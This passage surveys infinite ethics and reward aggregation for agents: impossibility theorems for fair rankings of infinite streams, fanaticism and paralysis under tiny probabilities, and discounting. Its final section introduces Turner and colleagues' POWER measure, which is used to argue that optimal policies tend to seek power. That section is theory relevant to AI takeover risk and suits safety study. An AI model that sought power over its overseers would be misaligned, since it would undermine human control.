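If we drop the requirements of continuity and numerical values, a complete ranking does exist. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved this for rewards between 0 and 1. His proof starts with the comparisons that the two axioms require. A reward sequence y is better than x if rearranging finitely many rewards in y can make it no worse than x at any step and better at one or more. This leaves most pairs unranked, but Edward Szpilrajn's lemma guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all these comparisons.

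The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule specifies which. Svensson's argument therefore proves that a ranking exists but does not show how it ranks any pair that the axioms leave unranked.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no explicit description was possible. Zame and the economist Luc Lauwers independently confirmed this. In Zame's proof for rewards of 0 and 1, a fair coin toss determines each entry of two streams, u and v. Suppose the event "u is better than v" has a probability.

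1. Rearranging finitely many entries of u or v has no effect on the ranking. By a standard theorem of probability, the Hewitt–Savage law, the event must then have a probability of 0 or 1.
2. Nothing distinguishes u from v in advance, so "v is better than u" has the same probability. The two events can't both be certain, so both have probability 0, and u and v are almost surely equally good.
3. Flip the first entry of u. The altered stream is also a sequence of fair coin tosses, so it too is almost surely as good as v. But strong Pareto ranks u and its altered copy one above the other, so they cannot both be equal to v.

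The event "u is better than v" is therefore non-measurable, meaning it has no probability. If rewards can be any numbers from 0 to 1, Zame's theorem needs only weak Pareto, under which a stream with a higher reward at every step is better. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, derives a non-Ramsey set, which also requires the axiom of choice. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

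Zame concludes that the axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics, which do not include the full axiom of choice, are not enough to prove that a complete ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exists. Zame also concludes that no formula can be proved to define such a ranking, even with the axiom of choice. A ranking that satisfies both conditions is therefore either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

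Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any ranking with finite anonymity fails to rank almost all pairs strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that some complete ranking satisfies both axioms and puts one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. They change Svensson's argument slightly so that the extension to a complete ranking adds no new ties. Two streams are then equally good only if rearranging finitely many entries of one gives the other, which has probability zero for two random streams.

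The pairs in which u is better contain no measurable set of positive size, and neither do the pairs in which v is better. Zame wrongly concluded that the two collections together contain none either. That inference can fail when the collections are not measurable. The theorems on explicit definition still hold, because their proofs use this step only after assuming, for contradiction, that the sets are measurable.

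No program could compute Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking. If a program reads two streams entry by entry and picks the better one after finitely many entries, the pairs for which it picks u form a measurable set. The same is true of a program that revises its answer as it reads, provided the answer eventually stops changing. Zame's theorem therefore rules out both kinds of program for any complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen add that their example is as non-measurable as possible, because the pairs in which u is better contain no measurable set of positive size, yet every measurable set that includes them all has size 1.

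### Counting only larger improvements

Another response is to weaken strong Pareto so that it requires a future to rank higher only when enough of its steps improve. The table shows when a real-valued score can satisfy both finite anonymity and each weaker condition. Every condition in the table applies only when no step gets worse.

| Improvements that must count | When a fair score exists |
|---|---|
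| At any one step (strong Pareto) | Never, if there are at least two possible rewards |
| At infinitely many steps | Never, if there are at least two possible rewards |
| At a share of steps that stays above some positive level in the long run | Only for finitely many possible rewards |
| At a share of steps that approaches 100% | Only for finitely many possible rewards |
| At all but finitely many steps (almost weak Pareto) | Only if the possible rewards contain no copy of the integers |
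| At every step (weak Pareto) | Only if the possible rewards contain no copy of the integers |

Dubey and Laguzzi (October 2026) prove in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that an explicit score satisfying these two axioms exists exactly when the possible rewards include no set ordered like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, which has no lowest or highest member. The rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition because any selection from them has a lowest member. The numbers between 0 and 1 don't, because they include …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. When the rewards don't meet the condition, every complete ranking that satisfies the two axioms is non-constructive in Lauwers's sense, so a designer can't write one down explicitly.

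When the rewards are whole numbers from 0 up, the construction first compares how often the lowest reward occurs in each stream. The stream with fewer occurrences is better. If the counts are equal, it compares the next lowest reward, and so on. If it reaches a reward that occurs infinitely often in both streams, the streams tie. Dubey and Laguzzi turn this ranking into a score. The score depends only on the counts, so even an infinite rearrangement of a stream leaves it unchanged. Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their order, so plans are time consistent.

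But an agent that followed this rule would behave badly. On the empty site, the large plant produces 0, 2, 2, 2, … and the small one 1, 1, 1, …. The agent builds the small plant because only the large plant's stream contains a 0. It would do the same if the large plant produced a billion per step after the first. The rule also ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1000, 1, 1000, … as equal, because both contain infinitely many 1s and the rule ignores all values above 1.

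A program can apply this rule to streams known to repeat eventually, because it can then work out every count. It cannot apply the rule to arbitrary streams by reading them one entry at a time, because another 0 could always appear later.

*A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* makes a similar trade. It extends leximin, which compares the worst-off generations first, then the next worst-off, and so on, to a complete ranking that stays the same however the generations are rearranged. The ranking achieves this by being insensitive to some generations.

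### What the designer of an agent can give up

A designer who has to program an agent, and who wants every improvement to count, has three options.

The designer can give up fairness between steps and use discounting, which meets all the other demands.

The second option is to give up completeness, which leads to overtaking or limit-discounted utilitarianism. Both are explicit and satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but they leave some pairs of futures unranked, so the agent needs another rule for those pairs.

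The designer can also restrict the streams that the agent has to compare. A program receives only a finite description of an infinite stream, and there are only countably many such descriptions. This removes Basu and Mitra's obstacle, because a countable list of streams can be scored one at a time, giving each new stream a number that fits its rank among those already scored. But a program still can't compute every comparison. No program can decide in general whether two descriptions generate the same stream, so the agent can't always distinguish a tie from an improvement at a single distant step.

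The third option works for stationary policies in a finite MDP, which are a much smaller class. One can rank them by gain and break ties by bias, as limit-discounted utilitarianism does.

- The ranking is complete, because every stationary policy has a gain and a bias.
- It satisfies strong Pareto, because a stream that is better at some step and never worse keeps its lead in the running totals. It therefore has either a higher gain or the same gain and a higher bias.
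- It satisfies finite anonymity. Swapping two rewards changes the running totals only between the two dates, so neither the gain nor the bias changes.
- It is explicit and computable. The gains and biases solve a finite set of linear equations, and if the rewards and probabilities are fractions, a program can find the exact solutions.

Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, the designer can also number them from best to worst. By Jonsson's theorem, any stationary policy that is optimal under another acceptable ranking is also optimal under this one.

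The ranking is still not continuous. The stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … ranks above 0, 0, 0, 0, …, but adding a millionth to every reward in the second stream raises its gain above 0 and reverses the order. An agent with small errors in its reward estimates may therefore get such comparisons wrong.

The restriction to stationary policies is essential. In an MDP with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, policies that may depend on the date can produce every stream of 0s and 1s, so all the impossibility theorems for these two rewards apply. The agent can still choose easily, since taking the reward of 1 at every step is better than any other policy. An agent does not need a complete ranking if it can identify one policy that is at least as good as all the others.

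### Infinite values instead of real ones

Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out scores that are real numbers, so it does not apply to Ord's, which are hyperreal numbers. Infinite sequences of real numbers represent the hyperreals, and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. For every set of positions, it must include either that set or its complement, but not both. It must also include every set that leaves out only finitely many positions, every set that contains a large set, and the intersection of any two large sets.

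A stream's running totals represent a hyperreal number, which is the stream's value. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has the totals 1, 2, 3, …, and its value is ω. The stream 1, 2, 3, … has the totals 1, 3, 6, …, so its value is ω(ω + 1)/2, by the usual formula for adding the first n whole numbers.

Hyperreals also distinguish among streams whose long-run average is 0. If an agent gets a reward of 1 only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, …, the value is √ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could have infinitely many years of experience on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for ever longer periods between spells of activity. Ord calculates that such a future may be worth only about log ω, compared with ω for one in which the civilisation flourishes at every step.

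Some values depend on the ultrafilter. The running totals of 1, −2, 3, −4, … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the set of odd numbers is large, the value is (ω + 1)/2, and if the set of even numbers is large, it is −ω/2. The stream is therefore either infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on which ultrafilter is chosen, and nothing in the stream determines that choice. To solve this, Ord accepts a comparison as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter.

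On this reading, one stream is better than another exactly when its running total eventually stays strictly ahead. If the lead disappears at infinitely many steps, some ultrafilter contains the set of those steps, and the comparison fails under that ultrafilter. Ord's ranking is therefore the same as a strict version of overtaking and leaves the same pairs of streams unranked.

A designer could choose one particular ultrafilter, which would give every stream a value and make the ranking complete. That ranking would satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so by Zame's theorem nobody could write it down. An agent that reapplied it at every step would also be time inconsistent, for the same reason as an agent that compares running totals only after even steps. The second agent ranks 1, 2, 0, 2, … above 2, 0, 2, 0, …, but reverses that order when the same reward is placed before both streams,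 because the original odd steps become even ones.

Ord suggests that averaging over all ultrafilters might remove the arbitrariness. Intuitively, half of them count the odd numbers as large and half the even numbers, so the stream 1, −2, 3, −4, … would be worth the average of (ω + 1)/2 and −ω/2, which is 1/4. Abel summation, which limit-discounted utilitarianism applies to the differences between two streams, gives the same answer. The agreement is suggestive, but Ord concedes that a suitable average is hard to define.

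### When the steps have no natural order

Overtaking ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because the first stream's running total is ahead by 1 after every odd step and tied after every even one. (Ord's strict version leaves them unranked because the totals keep tying.) Swapping every odd step with the even step after it turns each stream into the other, so the ranking reverses. This doesn't violate finite anonymity, which only covers rearrangements that move finitely many rewards.

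Other rearrangements have larger effects. Suppose we count the steps in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, …, with two even steps after each odd one. After 3k entries, the total is k for 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 2k for 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the second sequence now leads by k, which grows without limit.

This is acceptable if the entries are an agent's own rewards, which arrive in an order, but much harder to accept if they belong to different people. If infinitely many people live at the same time, there is no natural way to list them, and the choice of list would determine which outcome is better. Space presents the same problem. Ord's method can add up the value within a growing sphere, but the sphere needs a centre, and physicists generally hold that no point in space is special.

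Strong Pareto conflicts with the requirement that no rearrangement, finite or infinite, affects the value of an outcome. The streams 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … both contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so each is a rearrangement of the other and the requirement makes them equally good. But the second stream is better at the first step and equal at all the rest, so strong Pareto ranks it higher.

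Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, use a weaker condition. Permutation invariance requires only that the order of two outcomes stay the same when we rearrange the people in both outcomes in the same way. It doesn't require an outcome to be as good as its own rearrangement, so it is compatible with strong Pareto. But no complete ranking satisfies both. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell, and its proof is short:

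1. Let A and B be two infinite groups with no members in common. In one outcome everyone in A has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. In another, the members of B have 1 and everyone else has 0.
2. Suppose the outcome that favours A is better. Exchange the members of A with those of B, one for one. This turns each outcome into the other, so by permutation invariance the outcome that favours B is better too, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if we start by supposing that B's outcome is better. In a complete ranking, the two must be equally good.
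3. Now lower one member of A from 1 to 0. The remaining group is still infinite, so the argument in step 2 shows that the new outcome is also as good as the one that favours B.
4. The outcomes before and after the reduction are therefore equally good, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. This violates strong Pareto.

This result is stronger than the theorems about explicit definition because it rules out any complete ranking under permutation invariance, even with the axiom of choice. Under finite anonymity, a complete ranking does exist, though nobody can describe it.

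An agent that cares about everyone in an infinite universe and respects both conditions must therefore leave some outcomes unranked. Goodman and Lederman also determine which outcomes it can rank. To compare two outcomes, we add up the differences in each person's welfare between them. If the sum is the same in every order, even if it is infinite, it determines the ranking. If the sum depends on the order, the two outcomes are unranked.

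Under this rule, an agent can compare any two outcomes that differ for only finitely many people, and it prefers an outcome that helps infinitely many people and harms only a few. It cannot compare two outcomes if one gives infinitely many people a welfare of 1,000 instead of 0 and the other gives infinitely many other people a welfare of 1 instead of 0. For outcomes with finitely many welfare levels, Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and one further condition can compare any pair that this rule leaves unranked.

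The further condition, quasi-independence, says that if w is at least as good as v, then averaging each of them with the same third outcome, person by person and in the same proportions, preserves the order. This excludes views that give special importance to equality, and Goodman and Lederman accept it only as a starting point. Without the condition, a ranking can also make some comparisons it otherwise couldn't. For example, it can prefer an outcome where everyone in an infinite group has welfare 2 and everyone else has 0 to one where everyone in the group has 0 and everyone else has 1.

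When outcomes have infinitely many welfare levels, a ranking can also satisfy all three conditions and make more comparisons than the rule does. Suppose one outcome gives 1 to each member of an infinite group, while another gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, … to the members of a different group. Both groups' gains have infinite totals, so the sum of the differences depends on the order in which we add them, and the rule does not rank the outcomes. But Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that places the first outcome higher, because infinitely many people gain at least some fixed amount from it and only finitely many gain that much from the second. They leave open whether any ranking of such outcomes includes all the comparisons that the three conditions allow.

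## Small chances of an infinite future

The theorems about fair rankings treat outcomes as if an agent could choose them directly. Usually an agent can only change their probabilities, and a few of the outcomes may be infinitely good or bad. Bostrom describes two resulting threats: paralysis, where every act ranks as equally good, and fanaticism, where any chance of infinite value, however small, outweighs every finite gain or loss.

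### From paralysis to fanaticism

The argument for paralysis starts from a world with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, all of at least some fixed size. Bostrom thinks current cosmology makes such a world likely. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of value, which does not change an infinite total, so preventing a famine and causing one rank equally. Even a small chance of an infinite world has the same effect on expected totals.

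A single agent can face the same paralysis. Suppose it will receive 1 at every step forever, whatever it does, and can also collect a bonus of 10 today. With or without the bonus, its total is infinite and its long-run average is 1. Comparing the two streams step by step removes the paralysis, because the bonus puts the agent's running total ahead by 10 from today onwards. Overtaking therefore favours taking the bonus, as do average overtaking, limit-discounted utilitarianism and Blackwell optimality.

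Bostrom considers a different fix, the extended decision rule. Under this rule, an agent maximises the probability of an infinitely good world minus the probability of an infinitely bad one, and uses finite values only to break ties. This leads to fanaticism, because the agent would approve the certain destruction of a million species like ours if that raised the probability of an infinite good by 0.00000000000001%.

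The rule also compares only the probabilities of infinite futures, not how good those futures are. It ranks an 11% chance of 1 per step forever above a 10% chance of 100 per step forever. The long-run average and overtaking criteria choose the second option because they count the size of the rewards (an expected 10 per step against 0.11), but they are just as fanatical about small probabilities.

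### One chance in a trillion

Suppose an agent is almost certain to receive a million units of reward now, but can give them up to raise the probability of an unending future by one in a trillion. That future would bring 1 unit per step, and without it all later rewards are 0. Giving up the million changes the expected reward by −1,000,000 at the first step and by +10⁻¹² at every later step, so the expected running total catches up after about 10¹⁸ steps. If a step lasts one second, that takes about 32 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe.

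The sacrifice is better under the long-run average criterion because it raises the average by 10⁻¹², and the lost million has no effect on that average. It is better under overtaking because its expected running total is ahead from about step 10¹⁸ and the lead keeps growing. It is better under Blackwell optimality because its discounted value is higher for every γ close enough to 1.

These results hold even if the agent loses a trillion units instead of a million, or if the unending future brings only a millionth of a unit per step. Such changes only delay the break-even date. The guarantee that a finite MDP has a best policy doesn't help either, because this problem can be written as a finite MDP with a few states and bounded rewards, and its best policy is to make the sacrifice. In the example by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent also accepted large losses to reach a permanent reward,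 but it could keep trying until it succeeded, whereas here it has one attempt, which almost certainly achieves nothing.

With a fixed discount factor γ, by contrast, the extra chance is worth 10⁻¹² × γ/(1 − γ), so the agent would give up at most that much for it.

| 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price, roughly | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁶ |

At γ = 0.99 the agent would give up about a ten-billionth of a unit. To accept the trade, it would need a γ within about 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, which the usual 64-bit number format rounds to 1.

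An agent with Hutter's quadratic weights plans from the start to refuse the trade until it is about 10¹⁸ steps old and accept it from then on, and it follows that plan. It switches because, at step k, all later steps together have k times the weight of the present one.

Comparing complete histories before applying the probabilities does not settle whether to make the sacrifice. The sacrifice loses a million in reward in nearly every history and brings unlimited reward in a very few, so neither option is sure to turn out better. The agent could refuse because refusing will probably turn out better, but that kind of rule can rank options in a cycle. Suppose that in three equally likely cases option A gives 1, 2 and 3, option B gives 2, 3 and 1, and option C gives 3, 1 and 2. Then B beats A in two of the three cases, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two.

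### Could the far-fetched chances cancel out?

For every story in which making a sacrifice leads to an infinite good, someone can invent another in which refusing to make it does. Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) uses this idea against Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Their "many muggers" response adapts the objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different conduct. The mugger draws attention to one possible reward, but keeping the wallet may also carry tiny chances of great rewards.

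Bostrom objects that infinite values would have to cancel exactly. Suppose the chance of an infinite future if the agent refuses is 99.9999% of the chance if it makes the sacrifice. The sacrifice still raises the chance by 10⁻¹⁸, so it breaks even after 10²⁴ steps and is better under all three criteria. Estimates of such probabilities rest on hunches, loose analogies and the opinions of various authorities, which are extremely unlikely to balance exactly. The slightest hunch would then decide what the agent does. Rough cancellation may be good enough when the stakes are finite, but an agent that follows the long-run average acts on the sign of the difference, however small.

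### When an agent may ignore the rest of the universe

Tarsney and Wilkinson are more optimistic about ordinary decisions. They argue that someone who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world may reason as if only that part existed:

1. To compare two outcomes, add up the differences in value at each location (a person, or a point in space and time), as in Goodman and Lederman's rule. Almost every proposal for extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds accepts the answer when the sum does not depend on the order of addition.
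2. To compare two uncertain options, take each location and each level of value it might have. Multiply the level by the difference between the options in the probability of reaching it, and add up the results.
3. A location with the same probabilities under both options adds nothing to the sum, so the agent can leave it out.
4. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for a heat death that ends life as we know it. Our acts therefore affect the probabilities at only finitely many locations.
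5. It is enough to compare the expected totals at those locations.

In one example, the first three locations have an expected total value of 3 under one option and 2 under the other. Every later location is equally likely to have a value of 1 or 0 under both options. The first option is therefore better, even though the expected total over all locations is infinite under both.

The third step also covers locations that the agent may influence, but only in unpredictable ways. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations after the heat death will go on producing conscious brains forever, and what we do today may alter which ones appear. Because no one can predict how, the probability of any particular brain is the same whichever option we choose, so these brains don't affect the comparison between options.

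Speculative physics casts doubt on the fourth step. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that complete infinitely many operations in a finite time and simulate infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider these hypotheses improbable but not impossible. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it more likely that someone will use such technology, which changes the probabilities of what happens at infinitely many locations. Decisions about the long-term future probably have this effect, though everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast may not.

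Many choices that might affect infinitely many locations still have a clear answer. Bostrom was therefore too pessimistic in concluding that any probability of such an effect makes the expected effect of our acts undefined, so that paralysis returns. If an act raises the probability of an infinite population of happy people from 50% to 51%, every term in the sum is positive and the act is better. In another case, everyone in a possible infinite population gets a higher chance of welfare 2 and an equally reduced chance of welfare 1. The sum then contains infinitely many positive and negative terms, but measuring each person's welfare from a baseline of 1 removes the negative ones.

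These answers are fanatical, since no finite loss could reverse them. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this as a consequence of total utilitarianism with expected values.

Other cases may have no answer. Suppose an act makes the possible population more likely to exist, and that population contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Or suppose the act affects which values will govern that population, so that people's welfare is more likely to alternate between 2 and 6 than between 3 and 4. The sums depend on the order of addition, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think the options may be incomparable. They say such cases, if common, would be a good reason to give up the theory.

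An agent that cares only about its own rewards does not have this problem, because its steps come in an order. If the alternating levels are rewards at successive steps, their averages are 4 and 3.5, and overtaking favours a higher chance of the first pattern. This order is also why the agent gets a fanatical answer in the trillion-to-one case.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. Under this theory, infinite effects don't require exotic physics, because an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many near-copies of any agent, and the agent's choice is evidence about theirs. Bostrom suggests that this could reduce fanaticism, because saving a drowning child would be linked to infinitely many rescues, far more strongly than our acts are linked to a distant civilisation's technology. But the far-fetched scenarios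 would still dominate decisions if some of them involved a larger infinity.

### The price of refusing

Fanaticism can arise without any infinite values. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks whether one should accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of a gain, if the gain is large enough. Suppose an agent can swap a certain good for a 99.9% chance of something vastly better, then keep swapping, each time multiplying its chance by 0.999 and making the prize vastly larger. After 27,618 swaps, its chance of winning is below one in a trillion. If each swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain good it started with.

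Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to pass up an arbitrarily large gain than to accept a tiny increase in risk, which here means refusing one of the swaps however large the prize. Any theory that is neither reckless nor timid violates transitivity.

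Defenders of fanaticism warn that people misjudge small probabilities. Barrett accepts this (*In Defence of Moderation*) but replies that anti-fanatical convictions grow stronger with reflection. That is a reason to look for an acceptable form of timidity, though it doesn't remove timidity's drawbacks.

An agent with **bounded utility** gives its total reward a score that never exceeds some limit. Limiting the reward at each step is not enough, since those rewards are already bounded in the trillion-to-one case. Suppose a total of S scores S/(S + 10⁹), and an infinite total scores 1. The near-certain total of a million scores about 0.001, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unending future adds at most 10⁻¹² to the expected score, so the agent refuses the trade.

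This agent is timid. It prefers a guaranteed trillion, which scores 0.999001, to a 99.9% chance of an unending future, which scores 0.999. How much it values another million also depends on what it already has. If it has a trillion, another million adds only about a millionth of what the first million did. In ethics, this means the value of helping people now could depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant places and times. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this strange dependence on space and time, which Beckstead and Thomas use to argue for fanaticism. Ord objects to a bound, as he does to discounting, because it also changes our values in finite cases.

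Bounding the score can bring back paralysis, because an agent that is sure to get 1 per step forever already has the maximum score of 1, so the bonus of 10 adds nothing. Bostrom makes the same point about bounding the value of an infinite world.

Still, this reply is easier to defend for an agent's own goals than for ethics. As Bostrom notes, someone who declines Pascal's wager may not have an infinitely strong preference for heaven. This explanation is not available to a theory on which the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, but a designer can build an agent whose goals limit how much any outcome can be worth.

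A fixed discount factor stops the agent from giving up the million for a small chance of an unending future, but it does so because the rewards are delayed rather than because they are unlikely, which is a questionable reason. At γ = 0.99, the agent would refuse even if the unending future were certain, because 1 per step from the next step onwards is worth only 99 to it. Discounting over time also doesn't help when infinitely many people live at once. That case would require discounting over distance too, and Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we should care less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard.

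**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** An agent that treats every chance below one in a billion as zero also refuses the trade. But it is hard to decide which chances to compare with the threshold. After 30 coin tosses, each particular sequence has a probability below one in a billion, so an agent that checked complete histories one by one would ignore them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, defends this policy under the name Nicolausian discounting. It discusses a similar objection by Beckstead and Thomas, in which each outcome in a continuous range has probability zero. The agent has to group outcomes before applying the threshold, and its decision may depend on how it groups them.

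Small chances can also add up. A trillion independent chances of one in a trillion give a 63% chance of at least one success, but an agent that applies its probability threshold to each chance separately ignores them all. It would do better to apply the threshold to whole policies.

Bostrom argues that no threshold for ignoring small probabilities is suitable. If the threshold is low enough that we still consider the risk of a meltdown at a particular nuclear reactor, we must also consider the possibility that the world is infinite, which is more probable. This objection is weaker when the threshold is meant to prevent fanaticism. The relevant probability is then that one act will bring about an infinite good, which may be far less likely than a meltdown.

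One could instead ignore all infinite possibilities, whatever their probability. Bostrom's counterexample is a research council that can fund only one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group is exploring a theory on which the world is infinite, and the Cambridge group is exploring one on which it is finite. A council that ignores infinite worlds leaves out the cases in which the Oxford theory is true, so it funds Cambridge even though Oxford's application is slightly stronger.

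**Hyperreal expected values.** Assigning infinite numbers to futures avoids paralysis even under uncertainty. In one of Bostrom's examples, one act certainly produces a world worth ω + 2, where ω is again the value of 1 per step forever. Another act produces a world worth ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. The second act's expected value is ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better than the first exactly when p is below 1/3.

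But the trillion-to-one sacrifice has an infinite expected value, about 10⁻¹²ω − 1,000,000, and Ord concedes that the theory is fanatical. The theory can even favour giving up a certain infinite future, such as that of Dyson's hibernating civilisation, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of ω, because that chance is worth infinitely more than the certain future's log ω.

An agent could avoid this problem by giving unending futures an infinitely small probability, such as 1/ω. But then no finite amount of evidence could raise that probability to an ordinary one, so the agent could not learn that it was wrong.

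Ord guesses that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand. The sacrifice would be better, but people would be permitted not to make it. A forum *Summary* of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes another middle position, permissivism, which neither requires such gambles nor rejects them. Either view may be enough for a person who wants to know whether refusing is wrong. An agent built to maximise needs more, because permission to choose either option does not determine which one it will choose.

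### Reaching a wiser future first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the best thing to do for now is to help civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future, and to leave infinite projects to people who understand them better. His reason is that we understand infinite ethics badly and know little about which infinite effects are possible. He would trust those successors much more than he would trust anyone now living who makes drastic choices because of an argument about infinity.

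Bostrom had described a similar line of thought. If the most likely way to get infinite value is for our descendants to discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people, then we should make it more likely that they survive and use their powers well. Ending world hunger plausibly raises the chance of that and genocide plausibly lowers it, so the advice stays close to common morality.

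Bostrom was not satisfied with this justification, however. It implies that genocide is wrong ultimately because genocide lowers the chance of an infinite good, which seems too fragile a reason. The advice also depends on the empirical assumption that a more powerful civilisation would be wiser, but it may not be, and it could create infinite suffering.

Helping civilisation survive changes the chances that infinite populations will exist. Some of those populations may contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, as in Tarsney and Wilkinson's hard cases. If such prospects are incomparable, we cannot say that survival improves them. Following Carlsmith's advice would then require a provisional way to compare infinite prospects before anyone has found the right one.

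This advice also does not remove fanaticism from an agent that maximises its long-run average. Such an agent would still give up the million to raise the chance of a wise and unending future by one in a trillion. The advice works better as a limit on what people should do with an unfinished theory than as a goal to maximise. Even then, it needs some condition for when civilisation is wise enough to act. Otherwise each generation could leave the infinite projects to the next, as the agents in the procrastination paradox leave pressing the button to their successors.

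## Settling, waiting and keeping options open

Carlsmith advises reaching a wiser future before starting infinite projects, which means preparing first and settling later. A single agent faces the same kind of choice whenever it can accept a permanent arrangement now or keep looking for a better one.

### An illustration: settle now or study first

Suppose an agent can either settle immediately for a reward of 0.80 per step forever, or study for 100 steps with a reward of 0 and then settle for 0.81 per step forever. Settling is irreversible.

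Settling at once has a discounted value of 0.80/(1 − γ), and studying first has 0.81γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). A discounting agent therefore studies only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 0.80/0.81, which requires a γ above about 0.99988, or an effective horizon above about 5,600 steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent would study only if settling afterwards gave at least 2.19 per step.

The other three criteria favour studying. Studying has a gain of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for settling at once. After 100 steps the studying agent's running total is 80 behind, but it then recovers 0.01 per step, so it catches up after 8,100 steps and stays ahead. Studying is also Blackwell optimal, because it has a higher discounted value than settling at every γ above 0.99988.

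The table adds a case in which study achieves nothing and one in which it probably achieves nothing.

| Criterion | Study leads to 0.81 | Study leads to 0.80 | Study leads to 0.81 with a 1 in 1,000 chance, otherwise 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Settle | Settle | Settle |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9999 | Study | Settle | Settle |
| Long-run average | Study | Indifferent | Study |
| Overtaking | Study | Settle | Study |
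| Blackwell optimality | Study | Settle | Study |

The loss of 80 from useless study doesn't affect the long-run average, but it does count under overtaking and Blackwell optimality. Under all three criteria, the long shot in the last column is worth taking, although it takes about eight million steps on average to yield a gain.

With quadratic weights, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. At age k, the remaining weight is 1/k now and 1/(k + 100) after the study period, so the agent studies only if it is more than 8,000 steps old. If its clock starts at 1, it settles immediately and can't benefit from becoming more patient later.

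If the agent can study repeatedly, and each period of study halves the gap between the reward it can settle for and 1, it can settle for 0.9 after one period, 0.95 after two, and so on. With γ = 0.9999, it stops after four periods and settles for 0.9875. Under the other three criteria, it has no best time to stop, as with the growing prizes.

### What the best policies for different goals have in common

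In the illustration, the agent keeps its options open because it may find something better. Other researchers study where agents end up when they already know their environment and their goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hold a finite MDP fixed, vary its state rewards, and look for what the optimal policies have in common.

We can describe an agent's options by where it can spend its time. If the agent starts in state s and follows a deterministic stationary policy, the policy's **visit distribution** gives the expected number of visits to each state, counting a visit after t steps as γᵗ. Multiplying each entry by the state's reward and summing gives the policy's discounted value. If we instead multiply the entries by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, we get the policy's **recurrent state distribution**, the long-run share of time it spends in each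 state. For given rewards, the policy's gain depends only on this distribution.

A state's POWER measures how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best discounted value available from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and the expectation is over some distribution of bounded reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step.

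The paper's main example is a small graph without randomness. From the start, the agent can enter a dead end, go left or go right. On the left there are two states, A and B. It can stay at A, but from B it has to return to A. On the right there are C and D, and it can stay at either or move between them. For independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER has these values as γ approaches 1:

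| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay | 1/2 |
| A | Stay, or alternate with B | 7/12 |
| C | Stay, move to D and stay, or alternate | 2/3 |

The average of one random reward is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two is 2/3. A falls between these values because the agent can visit B only every other step.

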